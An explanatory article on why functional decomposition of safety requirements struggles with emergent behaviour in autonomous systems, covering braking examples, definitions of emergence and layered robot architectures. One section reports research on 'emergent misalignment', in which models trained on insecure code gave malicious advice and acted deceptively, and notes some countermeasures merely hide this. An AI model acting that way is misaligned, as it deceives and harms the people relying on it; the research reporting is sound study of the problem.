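# Emergent behaviour and the difficulty of predicting safety in autonomous systems

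## How a safety requirement is broken down to components

An autonomous system chooses its own actions in its environment without a person directing each one. Driverless cars, robot swarms and groups of AI agents that work on a task together are all autonomous systems. Engineers usually show that a system is safe by functional decomposition. They split its function, and the requirements on it, into functions and requirements for its parts, level by level, until they can check each requirement on a single part. They developed the method for equipment such as brakes, shut-down valves and railway signals. It is harder to apply to autonomous systems because much of what they do is emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of the parts and which nobody specified in any one of them. How much harder depends on what the method needs in order to work, which is easiest to see in a simple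 system.

### Terms

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary for people who assess the safety of robots, links autonomy to decisions that a person would otherwise make and that require some understanding of the situation. A car that has to tell a person from a lamp-post is therefore autonomous, while a kettle that switches itself off is only automatic. The line is not sharp, however. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) counts London's driverless Docklands Light Railway as autonomous, although barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its traffic. It focuses mainly on machines in open surroundings, whose goals nobody can write down completely. For example, the goal "Drive from York to London" leaves out nearly everything the driver has to do on the way.

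A system's architecture is how it is divided into components and how those components are connected. A component is a part with its own inputs and outputs that engineers can specify and test separately, such as a brake controller or an object detector. An architecture can be very coarse. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) divides an automated car into three components, one to sense the surroundings, one to plan what to do and one to act on the plan.

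A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some environmental conditions. Weak brakes are a hazard on any road, but they lead to an accident only when something is in the way. A safety requirement states what the system must or must not do to avoid a hazard or keep its risk acceptable. An integrity level is a grade, set by a safety standard, that determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a function. Engineers use the results of this work to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

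### From hazards to components

In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study sponsored by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) go through the early steps of this process one by one for an ordinary car brake system. The system has a pedal, hydraulics, and electronics for antilock braking, traction control and stability control. They followed ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

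They first drew a boundary around the brake system and recorded what it connects to. To find hazards, they listed the system's functions and worked out how each could go wrong. They also took every command that the driver or the controller can give and asked when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or keep it up for too long. Merging the two sets of results gave nine hazards for the whole vehicle, including unintended deceleration, insufficient deceleration and loss of sideways control.

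Each hazard then needs an integrity level. ISO 26262 has four, from A (the lowest) to D, plus a quality management (QM) class, for which it sets no special safety measures. Analysts place the hazard in a driving situation and score three things: severity of the injuries (up to 3), exposure, or how commonly the situation occurs (up to 4), and controllability, or how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). A table in the standard converts these scores to a level, which is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

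Becker and colleagues worked through 201 driving situations in this way. Loss of speed control while the driver brakes hard in heavy traffic at medium speed scored 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which gives a grade of D. A failure of stability control during an emergency swerve at high speed was just as deadly and just as hard to control, but such swerves are rare, so it scored 3, 2 and 3, which gives a B. Each hazard keeps the worst grade it receives in any situation. The grades involve judgement, and analysts can differ. For unintended propulsion, two analysts agreed on severity and exposure but disagreed on how well a driver could control the car, and they never reached consensus on the grade.

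ISO 26262 adapts an older and more general standard, IEC 61508, which defines its levels numerically. In its overview of that older standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) separates what a safety function has to do from how dependably it has to do it. Its example is a pressure vessel with a valve that should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, a function that should cut the risk by a factor of 150. That factor falls in level 2 of four, which covers reductions from 100 to 1,000. Level 1 covers 10 to 100, and each further level is ten times stricter than the one before. The level belongs to the safety function, so a valve or a processor has one only through the function it serves. The levels exist mainly because of what the IEC calls systematic failures, such as wrong specifications and software errors. Engineers can use statistics to estimate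 how often a relay wears out, but software errors are not caused by wear, and the best available protection against them is more rigour in writing and checking the program.

Becker and colleagues wrote eight safety goals from the nine hazards. Safety goals are safety requirements at the level of the whole vehicle. One of them, at grade D, is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking in all operating conditions, and it covers any failure to stop within the legal distance. They then searched the design for failures that could violate a goal and derived 198 requirements from the findings. They allocated these across the system, including 91 to the electronic control module, 27 to the sensors for the vehicle's motion, 10 to the brake modulator (the unit that adjusts hydraulic pressure), 7 to the power supply and 15 to the brake system in general. According to *On the Application of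 ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), one goal may entail several functional requirements, and several goals may share one requirement, which then inherits the highest grade among those goals.

The study ends with what the standard calls the concept phase. In later phases engineers refine the functional requirements into technical ones and, as *AD-EYE* (2019) describes for the same standard, allocate them at each stage to the elements of an increasingly detailed architecture. The builders of each component then verify it, or check it against its specification. Integrators join the components and test the connections. Finally the team validates the whole vehicle by checking whether the specification was right and whether the vehicle meets its safety goals on the road. Engineers draw this process as a V, with requirements going down the left arm and tests going up the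 right, so that each level of testing corresponds to the requirements at the same height. Becker and colleagues sketched 11 test scenarios for their brake and called them a small fraction of what a full validation might need.

McDermid and colleagues keep this structure for autonomous systems. Their process has eight phases, from the operating context and hazardous scenarios to verification, and the design phase still uses "hierarchical and iterative decomposition".

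### A braking requirement worked through

Suppose a car that travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) must stop within 13 m of the brake command, here a press on the pedal. The car covers some distance at full speed before the brakes take hold, and more while they slow it down. With speed v, delay t and constant deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

If the brakes decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s², the braking itself takes 100/10 = 10 m. That leaves 3 m for the delay, which is 300 ms at 10 m/s. The engineers can now divide these 300 ms among the components from pedal to wheel.

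| Component | Share of the delay | Distance at 10 m/s | A test of the component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal sensor | 20 ms | 0.2 m | Press the pedal on a bench and time the signal |
| Data bus | 10 ms | 0.1 m | Load the bus with its heaviest traffic and time a brake message |
| Controller | 70 ms | 0.7 m | Feed in recorded messages and time the slowest response |
| Hydraulics | 200 ms | 2.0 m | Send a command on a test rig and time the rise to full pressure |
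| Total | 300 ms | 3.0 m | |

Every test in the table can be done without a car. If each component stays within its share of the time and the brakes reach 5 m/s², the car stops within 13 m, which can be proved by adding up the shares. Such a requirement is composable, meaning that it is guaranteed to hold when every component meets its own requirement. Engineers can also divide the time differently. For example, a faster controller that needs only 40 ms would leave 230 ms for a cheaper hydraulic unit.

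A legal requirement can take the same form. According to a comparison of regulations on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, UN Regulation 13-H on light-vehicle brakes sets a stopping distance of 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres for a test at 100 km/h. With v in km/h, the first term is the distance travelled in 0.36 seconds at the initial speed. The second is the distance needed to stop at 6.43 m/s², the deceleration the comparison gives for the test. At 100 km/h, the terms are 10 m and 60 m.

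Engineers can divide a tolerable failure rate among components much as they divide up a time limit. Krook and colleagues start from a tolerable rate of collisions with pedestrians, for example one impact at less than 10 km/h in 100,000 hours of driving. They assume that on an urban road at 30 km/h a pedestrian gets in the way once in 100 hours. That makes 1,000 encounters in 100,000 hours, so the car may fail in one encounter out of 1,000. Engineers then give each component a rate at which it may violate its specification, and the combined rates must stay within that limit.

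### What the breakdown buys

The most obvious benefit is that components are smaller than the whole system and so easier to test. A bench test of a pedal sensor takes minutes and can cover its whole range, whereas Krook and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove an automated car safe by road driving alone in all but trivial surroundings. Small units also allow specialised methods such as mathematical proof, which may be feasible for a controller but far from feasible for the whole car.

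Breaking down the requirement makes faults easier to find. If the test car needs 13.5 m to stop, the extra half metre comes from either 50 ms of extra delay or slightly too little deceleration, and engineers can tell which from the four components' timing records. If the fault is in the hydraulic unit, they don't have to re-examine the controller software.

The breakdown also fits how the car industry is organised. A hydraulics supplier who has to deliver full pressure within 200 ms of a command can build the unit without reading the controller's code, though carmaker and supplier still have to agree on the technical requirements and plan the tests together. Beckers, Côté and colleagues designed the method in *A structured and systematic model-based development method for automotive systems* with this division between carmaker and supplier in mind. If the carmaker later changes supplier,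 the new unit has to pass the 200 ms test and some tests of the assembled car. The evidence for the other components remains valid as long as their connections to the unit stay the same.

### What the breakdown rests on

All these gains depend on engineers knowing the interfaces. In the braking example, the four shares add up to the total delay only if each component's time is measured from the moment the previous one's ends. If the bus sends brake messages at fixed intervals and a message has to wait 10 ms for its turn, one of the shares must include that wait. Otherwise every supplier meets its requirement and the car still overshoots by 10 cm. Becker and colleagues wrote a requirement for this kind of sum, in which the time to update a braking command has to reflect both the running time of the software and the response of the mechanical and hydraulic parts. They also describe a fault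 in the connection itself. If wheel-speed messages have too low a priority on the bus, the antilock function can keep releasing a brake after the wheel has stopped slipping, even though the sensor and controller both work as built.

The interactions must also be few enough to list. For the brake, Becker and colleagues found 722 separate causes that could lead to a dangerous command, including 162 harmful interactions with other components in the vehicle and 200 disturbances from outside. They could still list these causes because the system has only 15 kinds of command and six variables, such as speed, road surface and traffic, were enough to describe the driving situations.

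The component requirements, together with the engineers' assumptions about the environment, have to imply the system requirement. In the braking example, it is easy to overlook the assumption that the road has a friction coefficient of about 0.5, which a deceleration of 5 m/s² needs. Dry asphalt provides that much friction, but ice does not. Krook and colleagues describe two ways the implication can fail. The component requirements may permit something that the system requirement forbids, or they may leave out something that it demands. Component tests reveal neither gap, since every component passes. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) stresses that a traceable link from each requirement to the one above is not enough, and that engineers have to justify why the lower requirements suffice.

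Engineers often break safety requirements down to components less rigorously than they test. *Correct-by-construction* (Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2019) noted a large literature on proving that given component requirements combine correctly, but very little on deriving them rigorously from system requirements. It proposed using contracts, which are specifications that state what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds, and tried this approach on a cruise control. There is also some evidence that specifications are a common source of failure in practice. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, which traced 44 per cent to the specification and 15 per cent to design and implementation. The sample is small and from another industry, but careful component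 testing would have done little to prevent that 44 per cent, because a component can comply perfectly with a wrong specification.

In the brake study, Becker and colleagues examined what happens if a braking request from another system, such as adaptive cruise control, is lost or garbled on the way. They left out failures inside the other system that lead it to send the wrong request. Part 9 of ISO 26262, as ISO (2018) summarises it, also leaves out nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. These omissions are workable with a human driver, who decides when to brake. In a driverless car, software decides, and the car can approach a pedestrian too fast to stop in time even if its brakes keep to every share of the 300 ms. What can engineers still show about a system's safety when they know its interfaces only in part, when its interactions are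 too many to list, or when every component meets its requirement but the whole still does something dangerous?

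## What emergent behaviour means

When every component meets its requirement and the whole system still does something dangerous, engineers often attribute this to emergence, a term from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, George Henry Lewes gave the word a technical sense in 1875, and later uses roughly mean that something arises from more basic things yet is new, or irreducible, with respect to them. People disagree about what "new" and "irreducible" require, so an ordinary car brake shows emergence on some readings, while on others perhaps nothing that engineers build does.

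### Surprise and missed behaviour

Many engineers define emergent behaviour in terms of surprise. Johnson's survey of the term, *What are Emergent Properties and How Do They Affect the Engineering of Complex Systems?* (2006), describes emergent properties as unexpected behaviours that stem from interaction between an application's components and their environment. *Engineering Emergence*, by Stepney, Polack and Turner, quotes a more careful definition from research on artificial life. Under this definition, designers program the interactions in one language and observers describe the resulting behaviour in another. The behaviour is emergent if it surprises the observers because the link between the two is not obvious to them.

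Stepney and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on the observer's ignorance. Their example is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells switch on and off by fixed rules. If emergence required surprise, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw one, and not even then if they had already heard it described.

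Accidents raise the same difficulty. Ladkin (2022), in *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties*, lists the Boeing 737 MAX. A fault in its flight-control software, MCAS, could move the pitch trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down, far out of position. The hazard analysis rested on the assumption that pilots would cut the power to the trim and wind it back by hand, which is almost impossible when the aerodynamic forces are strong. Ladkin adds that people in aviation knew this in the 1960s, but later designers seem to have overlooked it. By the surprise test, the property was emergent for the new designers but not for their predecessors, whereas a safety case needs a definition of emergence that gives the same result for both groups.

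Johnson's survey also reports the view that emergent behaviour is behaviour that functional decomposition cannot identify. Using this definition would make the safety argument circular, because the claim that decomposition misses emergent behaviour would be true by definition rather than a finding about cars or swarms. The definition also doesn't specify whose decomposition counts, and a second team might divide the system differently and find what the first team missed.

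### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence for a system made of parts, with a rule that fixes how each part's state changes from one moment to the next. A feature of the whole is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters from outside if the system is open, and the outcome of every chance event if the rule involves chance. The definition doesn't refer to observers or decomposition.

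The Game of Life shows that very simple rules can produce emergent behaviour. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three neighbours are alive. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. The computation needed to find this out grows with the number of steps, whereas the formula for a car's stopping distance takes the same few operations at any speed.

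In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a talk on failures in complex systems, Rushby doubts that emergence is more than a name for ignorance. He thinks qualities are emergent until people learn how to explain them, and then become "resultant", meaning that they follow straightforwardly from the parts. For example, chemists had good theories of chemical behaviour before quantum mechanics explained it. Bedau had anticipated this objection. His definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. Even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous speed would have to go through the steps to derive an emergent behaviour.

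Bedau's reply is right about the definition but harder to apply to a particular case. He admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can be derived only by simulation, and he relies on experience instead. There is a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern in the game, whether the pattern will ever settle down, because a universal computer can be built inside the game. Engineers will rarely have even this kind of proof for a particular machine, but they have to run the system whether no shortcut exists or nobody has found one. Being able to explain a behaviour doesn't always remove that need, since every step of the R pentomino is already well explained.

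Another complaint is that the definition covers too much. For example, a knife's capacity to slice bread may be weakly emergent with respect to its molecules. Bedau accepts this and says that weak emergence is the norm. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would also require that the behaviour of the whole be compressible, meaning that it can be described much more briefly than by listing all its states. This may well be a better account of what scientists find interesting, but it matters less for safety, because behaviour can be dangerous whether or not it is compressible.

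### New concepts and strong emergence

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues write for engineers who join independent systems, each a combination of computers and physical machinery, into a larger one. They call a phenomenon of the whole emergent if it is of a new kind compared with anything the parts show in isolation, so that explaining it takes concepts that have no place in a description of the isolated parts. They call all other phenomena of the whole resultant. They also want a definition that does not depend on the observer, so a phenomenon stays emergent after somebody has explained it.

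One of the paper's examples is a set of clocks that correct each other. A set of at least 3k + 1 clocks keeps good time if no more than k are faulty, so four clocks can tolerate one faulty clock. A single clock can't keep good time once it fails, so the set's fault tolerance counts as emergent. Yet engineers can prove that the set works and write a specification for each clock. The definition is objective, but it includes many behaviours that engineers can handle well by breaking the system's requirements down into requirements for each part.

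Strong emergence, in the version Bedau criticises, is the far bolder idea that a property of the whole depends on the parts but also acts on them directly, with a causal power that is not just their combined effect. Consciousness is the usual candidate. The Engineering Professors' Council's *Understanding emergence in complex engineering systems* gives it as the example and treats most emergence in engineering as weak. Bedau finds strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic". He also notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, then about 25 years old, as evidence that science needed it.

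Some engineers use "weak emergence" and "strong emergence" differently. A presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, applies the first term to the flight of an aircraft whose parts cannot fly alone, and the second to whatever analysis cannot predict in advance. Much of what fits this definition of strong emergence is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

Schmickl (2022) argues in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* that weak emergence can give rise to strong emergence. He tried to predict large-scale properties of the Game of Life. Simple models of the whole system did well after he fitted them to simulation data, but a model built from the behaviour of single cells failed badly. This is good evidence against using that kind of model to predict the whole. It doesn't show that the cells and their rules are insufficient to determine the large-scale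 properties, because running the rules still produces the right result, which is all that Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires.

### Six test cases

Examples make the definitions easier to compare. Two of the six cases below have two rows each because the answer depends on exactly what one wants to know.

| Case | Classification | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of an aircraft | Sum | Add the weights of the parts |
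| Braking distance of a car | Predictable product of interaction | Put speed, delay and deceleration into a formula |
| Path of a lone glider | Predictable product of interaction | Work out one cycle of four steps and repeat it |
| Whether a random pattern soon produces a glider | Weakly emergent, in general | Run it |
| Whether dense traffic can jam without an obstacle | Predictable product of interaction | Analyse a model of how drivers follow each other |
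| When and where such a jam forms | Weakly emergent | Run a simulation with those drivers |
| Whether two programs can deadlock | Predictable product of interaction | Compare the order in which they take their locks |
| Whether a flock keeps together | Weakly emergent, unless someone has a proof for its rules | Run it |

An aircraft's weight is the sum of its parts' weights, however many parts it has. Stepney and colleagues exclude such totals from emergence because describing the whole needs no concepts beyond those used for the parts. Braking distance is different because a part such as a pedal sensor has no braking distance on its own. It fits the category of "simple emergence" in SEBoK's *Emergence*, an article in an online handbook of systems engineering. The article's example is controlled flight, which wings, engines and controls produce only together, but in an orderly way. Braking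 distance would probably also count as emergent under Kopetz and colleagues' definition, but the requirement on it is still composable.

The glider in Conway's Game of Life is the favourite illustration of emergence, and both Kopetz and colleagues and Stepney and colleagues use it. On an empty grid, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so people can work out without a simulation that it will move 1,000 cells in 4,000 steps. Bedau's example of a weakly emergent property is instead whether a random starting pattern will soon produce a glider. People can still run many random patterns to measure how often gliders appear, and they can easily see that some patterns, such as a grid of dead cells, will never produce one.

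Rushby says traffic jams look emergent until the model includes the fact that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake. More refined models predict "phantom" jams, waves of slow traffic with no obstacle at the front. So a road authority can know that jams will form on a crowded motorway without knowing exactly where or when, because that depends on when each driver brakes and how strongly the next one reacts.

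Kopetz and colleagues illustrate deadlock with a system that sells seats. One type of program locks the payment record and then the seat record, while another type locks them in the opposite order. Only one program at a time can hold each lock. Any number of programs of a single type can run together without trouble. When the types mix, one program may hold the payment record while another holds the seat record, and each waits forever for the other, even though the hardware is working correctly. Nobody can predict, even in theory, which of two exactly simultaneous requests will get a lock, so a particular run may be unpredictable. But anyone who compares the two orders can see that deadlock is possible, and giving every program the same order prevents it. Deadlock puzzled engineers until about 1970, and students now learn how to avoid it. Of the cases here, it best fits Rushby's remark about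 explanation.

In a simulated flock, each bird follows simple rules about its own movement, and its surroundings are mostly other birds. Stepney and colleagues treat the flock as emergent because the rules contain no instruction to form one. For some rules and starting positions, it may be possible to prove that the birds stay together. Without a proof, designers have to run the flock to find out, and each run shows only what happens under the conditions they included. If the flock consists of real drones, those conditions also have to include wind, obstacles and radio interference.

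### Emergence that designers want and emergence that they don't

Emergent behaviour can be what designers want, as when a drone swarm keeps together. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, describes the whole purpose of building a system as obtaining some emergent behaviour while avoiding the rest. Kopetz and colleagues classify emergent behaviour by whether it is beneficial or harmful and whether it was expected, and they worry most about behaviour that is both harmful and unexpected. Deadlock was once in that group, but designers now expect it, so they can guard against it.

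The same mechanism can produce both good and bad results. In a large plant, sensors send alarm messages to a control centre and send them again if no acknowledgement arrives in time. Normally this protects against lost messages. But a single serious fault can set off many alarms at once, which slows the network and delays the acknowledgements. The sensors, working exactly as designed, then repeat their messages and slow the network further, until communication may collapse.

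Rushby uses the term "emergent misbehaviour" for failures that nobody predicted from the components, their interactions or the design. His examples include blackouts of power and telephone networks, features of telephone systems that interfere with each other, and the mid-air collision at Überlingen. He is sceptical of the vocabulary and suspects that most of these failures were merely unexpected, but he finds it useful to ask how a system can fail after engineers have verified everything they set out to verify.

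Engineers may verify a system's components and show that the assembled design has properties P, Q and R, yet the system can still fail on a property S that nobody wrote down. Suppose that every car in a line can stop from 10 m/s within 13 m, as required, and that its software brakes 10 per cent harder than the car ahead as a precaution. If the leader brakes gently at 2 m/s², the tenth car behind it has to brake at 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 m/s², which is more than the 5 m/s² its brakes can deliver. Each car passes its own test, but the specification omits the requirement that braking must not grow from car to car, which makes sense only for a line of cars. Rushby similarly argues that such properties are easy to miss because stating them may need a vocabulary that the component specifications lack. He takes an example from Black and Koopman, who note that "collision" has no meaning at the level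 of a brake.

The growth in this example can be found with one line of arithmetic, so emergent misbehaviour need not be weakly emergent. Sometimes a better list of requirements would have been enough to catch it. As Rushby says, engineers who had tried to verify S would have found the failure. The difficulty is thinking of everything one will care about in a complicated system.

An interaction can also escape notice. Rushby writes the situation in logical notation:

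A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q, but A‖B‖C ⊬ P

Suppose a car's brake controller and hydraulics together stop it within 13 m, and the controller and an event recorder together store data on every hard stop. When all three run together, the recorder requests its data over the same bus as the brake command and at the same moment. If this delays the command by 50 ms, a car travelling at 10 m/s that previously just met the limit overshoots it by half a metre. This happens even though all three components behave correctly, including the recorder, whose only stated task is to store the data. Rushby gives this sort of interaction as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

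### Randomness, complexity and component failure

Emergence and randomness are different, but they are easy to confuse because both make behaviour hard to predict. The Game of Life is full of weak emergence, yet it involves no chance. A single sensor with random noise in its readings shows no emergence, and engineers can describe the noise by testing the sensor alone. Chance and emergence can also occur together, as in a flock in gusty wind.

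Complexity is closer to emergence, but it isn't the same thing. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Read our new engineering safety factfiles* (2022) attributes complexity to the nature of a system's interactions rather than to the number of interactions or elements. This fits the test cases. An aircraft has many parts, but its weight is just the sum of theirs, while the R pentomino's complex behaviour came from only five live cells and two rules.

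A component failure means that a part no longer meets its specification. For example, a valve may stick, and testing the valve reveals the fault. In the deadlock and the line of cars, no part is broken, so replacing one with an identical new part would change nothing. But a failure can start an emergent process. The alarm shower begins with a real fault in the plant, and the network then collapses because of how working sensors respond to it.

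### Two other meanings in AI

In research on language models, "emergent" has little to do with components and their requirements. "Emergent abilities" are abilities that larger models have and smaller ones seem to lack, so the comparison is between different models, whereas the safety argument compares a single system with its own parts. The phrase became common in this sense in 2022. By 2023, critics had argued that some of the sudden jumps in ability were gradual improvements that looked sudden because of all-or-nothing scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites attempts to understand these abilities through training loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, instead of size alone.

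The term "emergent misalignment" dates from February 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious advice and act deceptively on unrelated subjects (Willison, 2025). The peer-reviewed account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026), appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original experiments found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on 8 selected questions and in 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

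By late 2026 there was little doubt that emergent misalignment was real, but researchers still disagreed about its cause and how to measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that other groups have produced it in many model families and with many kinds of training data. Their own tests of 8 models on 13 training sets showed that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. Known countermeasures reduce the effect without removing it, and some only hide it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers experimental evidence about the cause from one model. Blocking a set of internal directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding the same directions to the original model, without that training, produced misaligned answers. Zhang,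 Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activity inside a model before the narrow training could predict some of the later variation in misalignment between questions.

Betley and colleagues explain in their supplementary notes that they took "emergent" from machine learning. In their experiments, the term describes a change in a single model after training. If such a model becomes part of a larger system, its bad behaviour may be a component failure, which tests of the model alone could in principle find. The behaviour is emergent in the engineering sense only when the danger comes from the model's interaction with the other parts of the system or with the world.

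### Why weak emergence is enough

The safety argument needs a fairly modest premise, that for some requirements, testing the components and calculating from the results does not settle whether the whole system complies. This follows from weak emergence. If the only way to find out whether a flock of drones stays together is to run the flock, then bench tests on single drones cannot show it, however thorough they are. The premise does not depend on whether the behaviour surprises anyone. Nor is it true by definition, since a proof of whether a particular flock stays together would refute it for that flock.

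If strong emergence exists, even a complete simulation of a system's parts could miss something. But driverless cars are hard to predict even without it. Bedau observes that predicting an open system requires advance knowledge of everything that will enter it from outside, which people have only "in principle". For a car in a city, this includes every pedestrian who will step off a kerb. The argument therefore does not depend on whether strong emergence exists.

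## Architectures that rely on emergent behaviour

Designers who rely on emergent behaviour specify fairly simple parts and let much of the system's behaviour arise from interaction. This avoids the need to write down every action in advance, which is hard for a robot in a busy office and probably impossible for a car in a city. However, the design documents then don't describe the behaviour that emerges.

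### A robot built in layers

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that the dominant view in the mid-1980s divided a mobile robot's control system by function into sensing, planning and execution. These robots built a single model of their surroundings and planned from it. Harper (2000), in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, reports that they worked in rooms with plain walls and simple blocks but failed almost completely outdoors. Some stood still because the model kept changing and they had to keep replanning. Others followed an outdated plan and hit things. Shadows changed the apparent shape of objects, so a robot might recognise a block at noon and misclassify it in the evening. Harper admits that slow computers were partly the cause of these failures.

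Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the robot's control system by behaviour instead. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) lists eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects (level 0) to reasoning about how objects behave (level 7). Brooks built the first two and part of the third. Each level has its own layer of small modules, which run at the same time and send each other short messages. No module is in charge of the others, but a module in a higher layer can suppress a message in a lower layer and substitute its own. Brooks called this design a subsumption architecture.

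Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things. The Sonar module turns echoes into a map of nearby obstacles. If the map shows something straight ahead, Collide sends a halt signal, whether or not the robot is moving. Feelforce treats each obstacle as a repulsive force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. When the total becomes significant, Runaway commands the robot to turn and move away. With this layer alone, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

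Level 1 makes the robot wander. Its Wander module produces a new heading about every ten seconds. The Avoid module combines this heading with the force from level 0 and sends the result to the drive modules in place of the Runaway module's command.

Level 2 makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook stops the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Pathplan then sends headings towards the far end of the corridor to Avoid, and these replace the random headings until the robot has covered roughly the right distance. Brooks meant to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but the trials he reported used sonar.

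None of these modules contains the robot's route. Pathplan comes closest, but it holds only a direction and a distance, ignoring obstacles. Suppose its output is a northward pull of strength 1, and an obstacle 1 m away pushes with the same strength. A box 2 m away to the north-west then pushes south-east with strength 1/4. The two forces add up to 0.82 north and 0.18 east, a heading about 12 degrees east of north. With the box 1 m away, the heading is 67.5 degrees east of north. The robot therefore curves round the box, and it changes course again when a person walks past. To work out the route in advance, someone would have to repeat the sum at every step and know where everybody in the room was going to walk.

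The interaction can also produce behaviour that looks planned. Sometimes a sonar error made the robot choose a goal behind a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled, and the robot stopped because Avoid sent no command for such a small movement. Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a new search, so the robot could leave for somewhere else even though no module was designed to escape from walls.

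*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) argued for building a robot as a set of parallel activities that all connect to the world through perception and action but hardly connect to each other. A wiring diagram of such a robot therefore shows only part of how its modules interact. When one module's command moves the robot, the sonar readings change, and the new readings change what other modules do.

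Brooks had several reasons for accepting this. The robot can pursue several goals at once because the layers run side by side. If a higher layer is too slow to produce a result, the lower layers still produce sensible but less capable behaviour. Engineers can add a layer, and a processor to run it, without rebuilding the existing ones. They can also test the robot as soon as the first layer works, whereas the older design needs at least a basic version of every part before the robot can move.

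Testing layer by layer does not show that a tested behaviour will stay the same once higher layers are added. In his 1986 paper, Brooks recommends debugging level 0 thoroughly and never altering it afterwards. However, Avoid, a level 1 module, replaces the commands of Runaway, a level 0 module. Collide can still halt the robot, so the tests of halting remain useful, but moving away from an approaching person now depends partly on Avoid, which did not exist when level 0 passed its tests.

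The experimental evidence is also modest. The robot hit nothing in several hours of operation, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. A later history of his ideas, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him admitting that with emergence there is "no a priori guarantee that this will always work". He added that carefully designing the simple behaviours and their interactions often works.

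### Harper's case for many simple agents

Harper wrote as a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, in a laboratory that studied behaviour-based robots and swarms. He hoped that engineers would eventually use such designs in safety-critical systems. Researchers there thought that designers of large systems with many interacting agents should spread the work of processing information as widely as possible. If intelligent behaviour comes from the interactions, each agent can be simpler, and a simpler agent should be more reliable.

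This is plausible because the modules can be simple. None of those in Brooks's robot needed more than sixteen internal states, which an engineer can examine one by one, though the small programs they call need separate checks. The modules also don't have to wait for each other or share memory. Harper points out that this removes much of what makes ordinary control computers complicated, and considers it one of the main reasons the architecture might suit safety-critical work. His best example is a robot built by Jonathan Connell, which wandered round an ordinary office, collected empty drinks cans and avoided the people who came and went.

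But reliable agents do not necessarily make a reliable system. If a task needs 20 agents, each works with probability 0.99, and their failures are independent, the probability that all 20 work is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Spreading the responsibility helps if the group can manage without some of its members and if the working members interact safely. Harper's argument addresses the reliability of each agent and leaves most of the group's reliability and safety to methods of analysis that he and others were still developing. His own method had worked in simulations of a pole balanced on a cart.

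He described his ideas as suitable for research only. He repeated other engineers' advice that anyone who had to put AI into a safety-critical system in 2000 should design the AI out or else isolate it behind conventional interlocks, and should withdraw from the project if neither was possible.

Harper also doubted that an autonomous system could meet the failure rates that aviation demands. The European guidance he cites for large aircraft starts from about one fatal accident per million flying hours and attributes a tenth of these to system failures. It assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident. Each failure may then occur at most

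10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ times per hour

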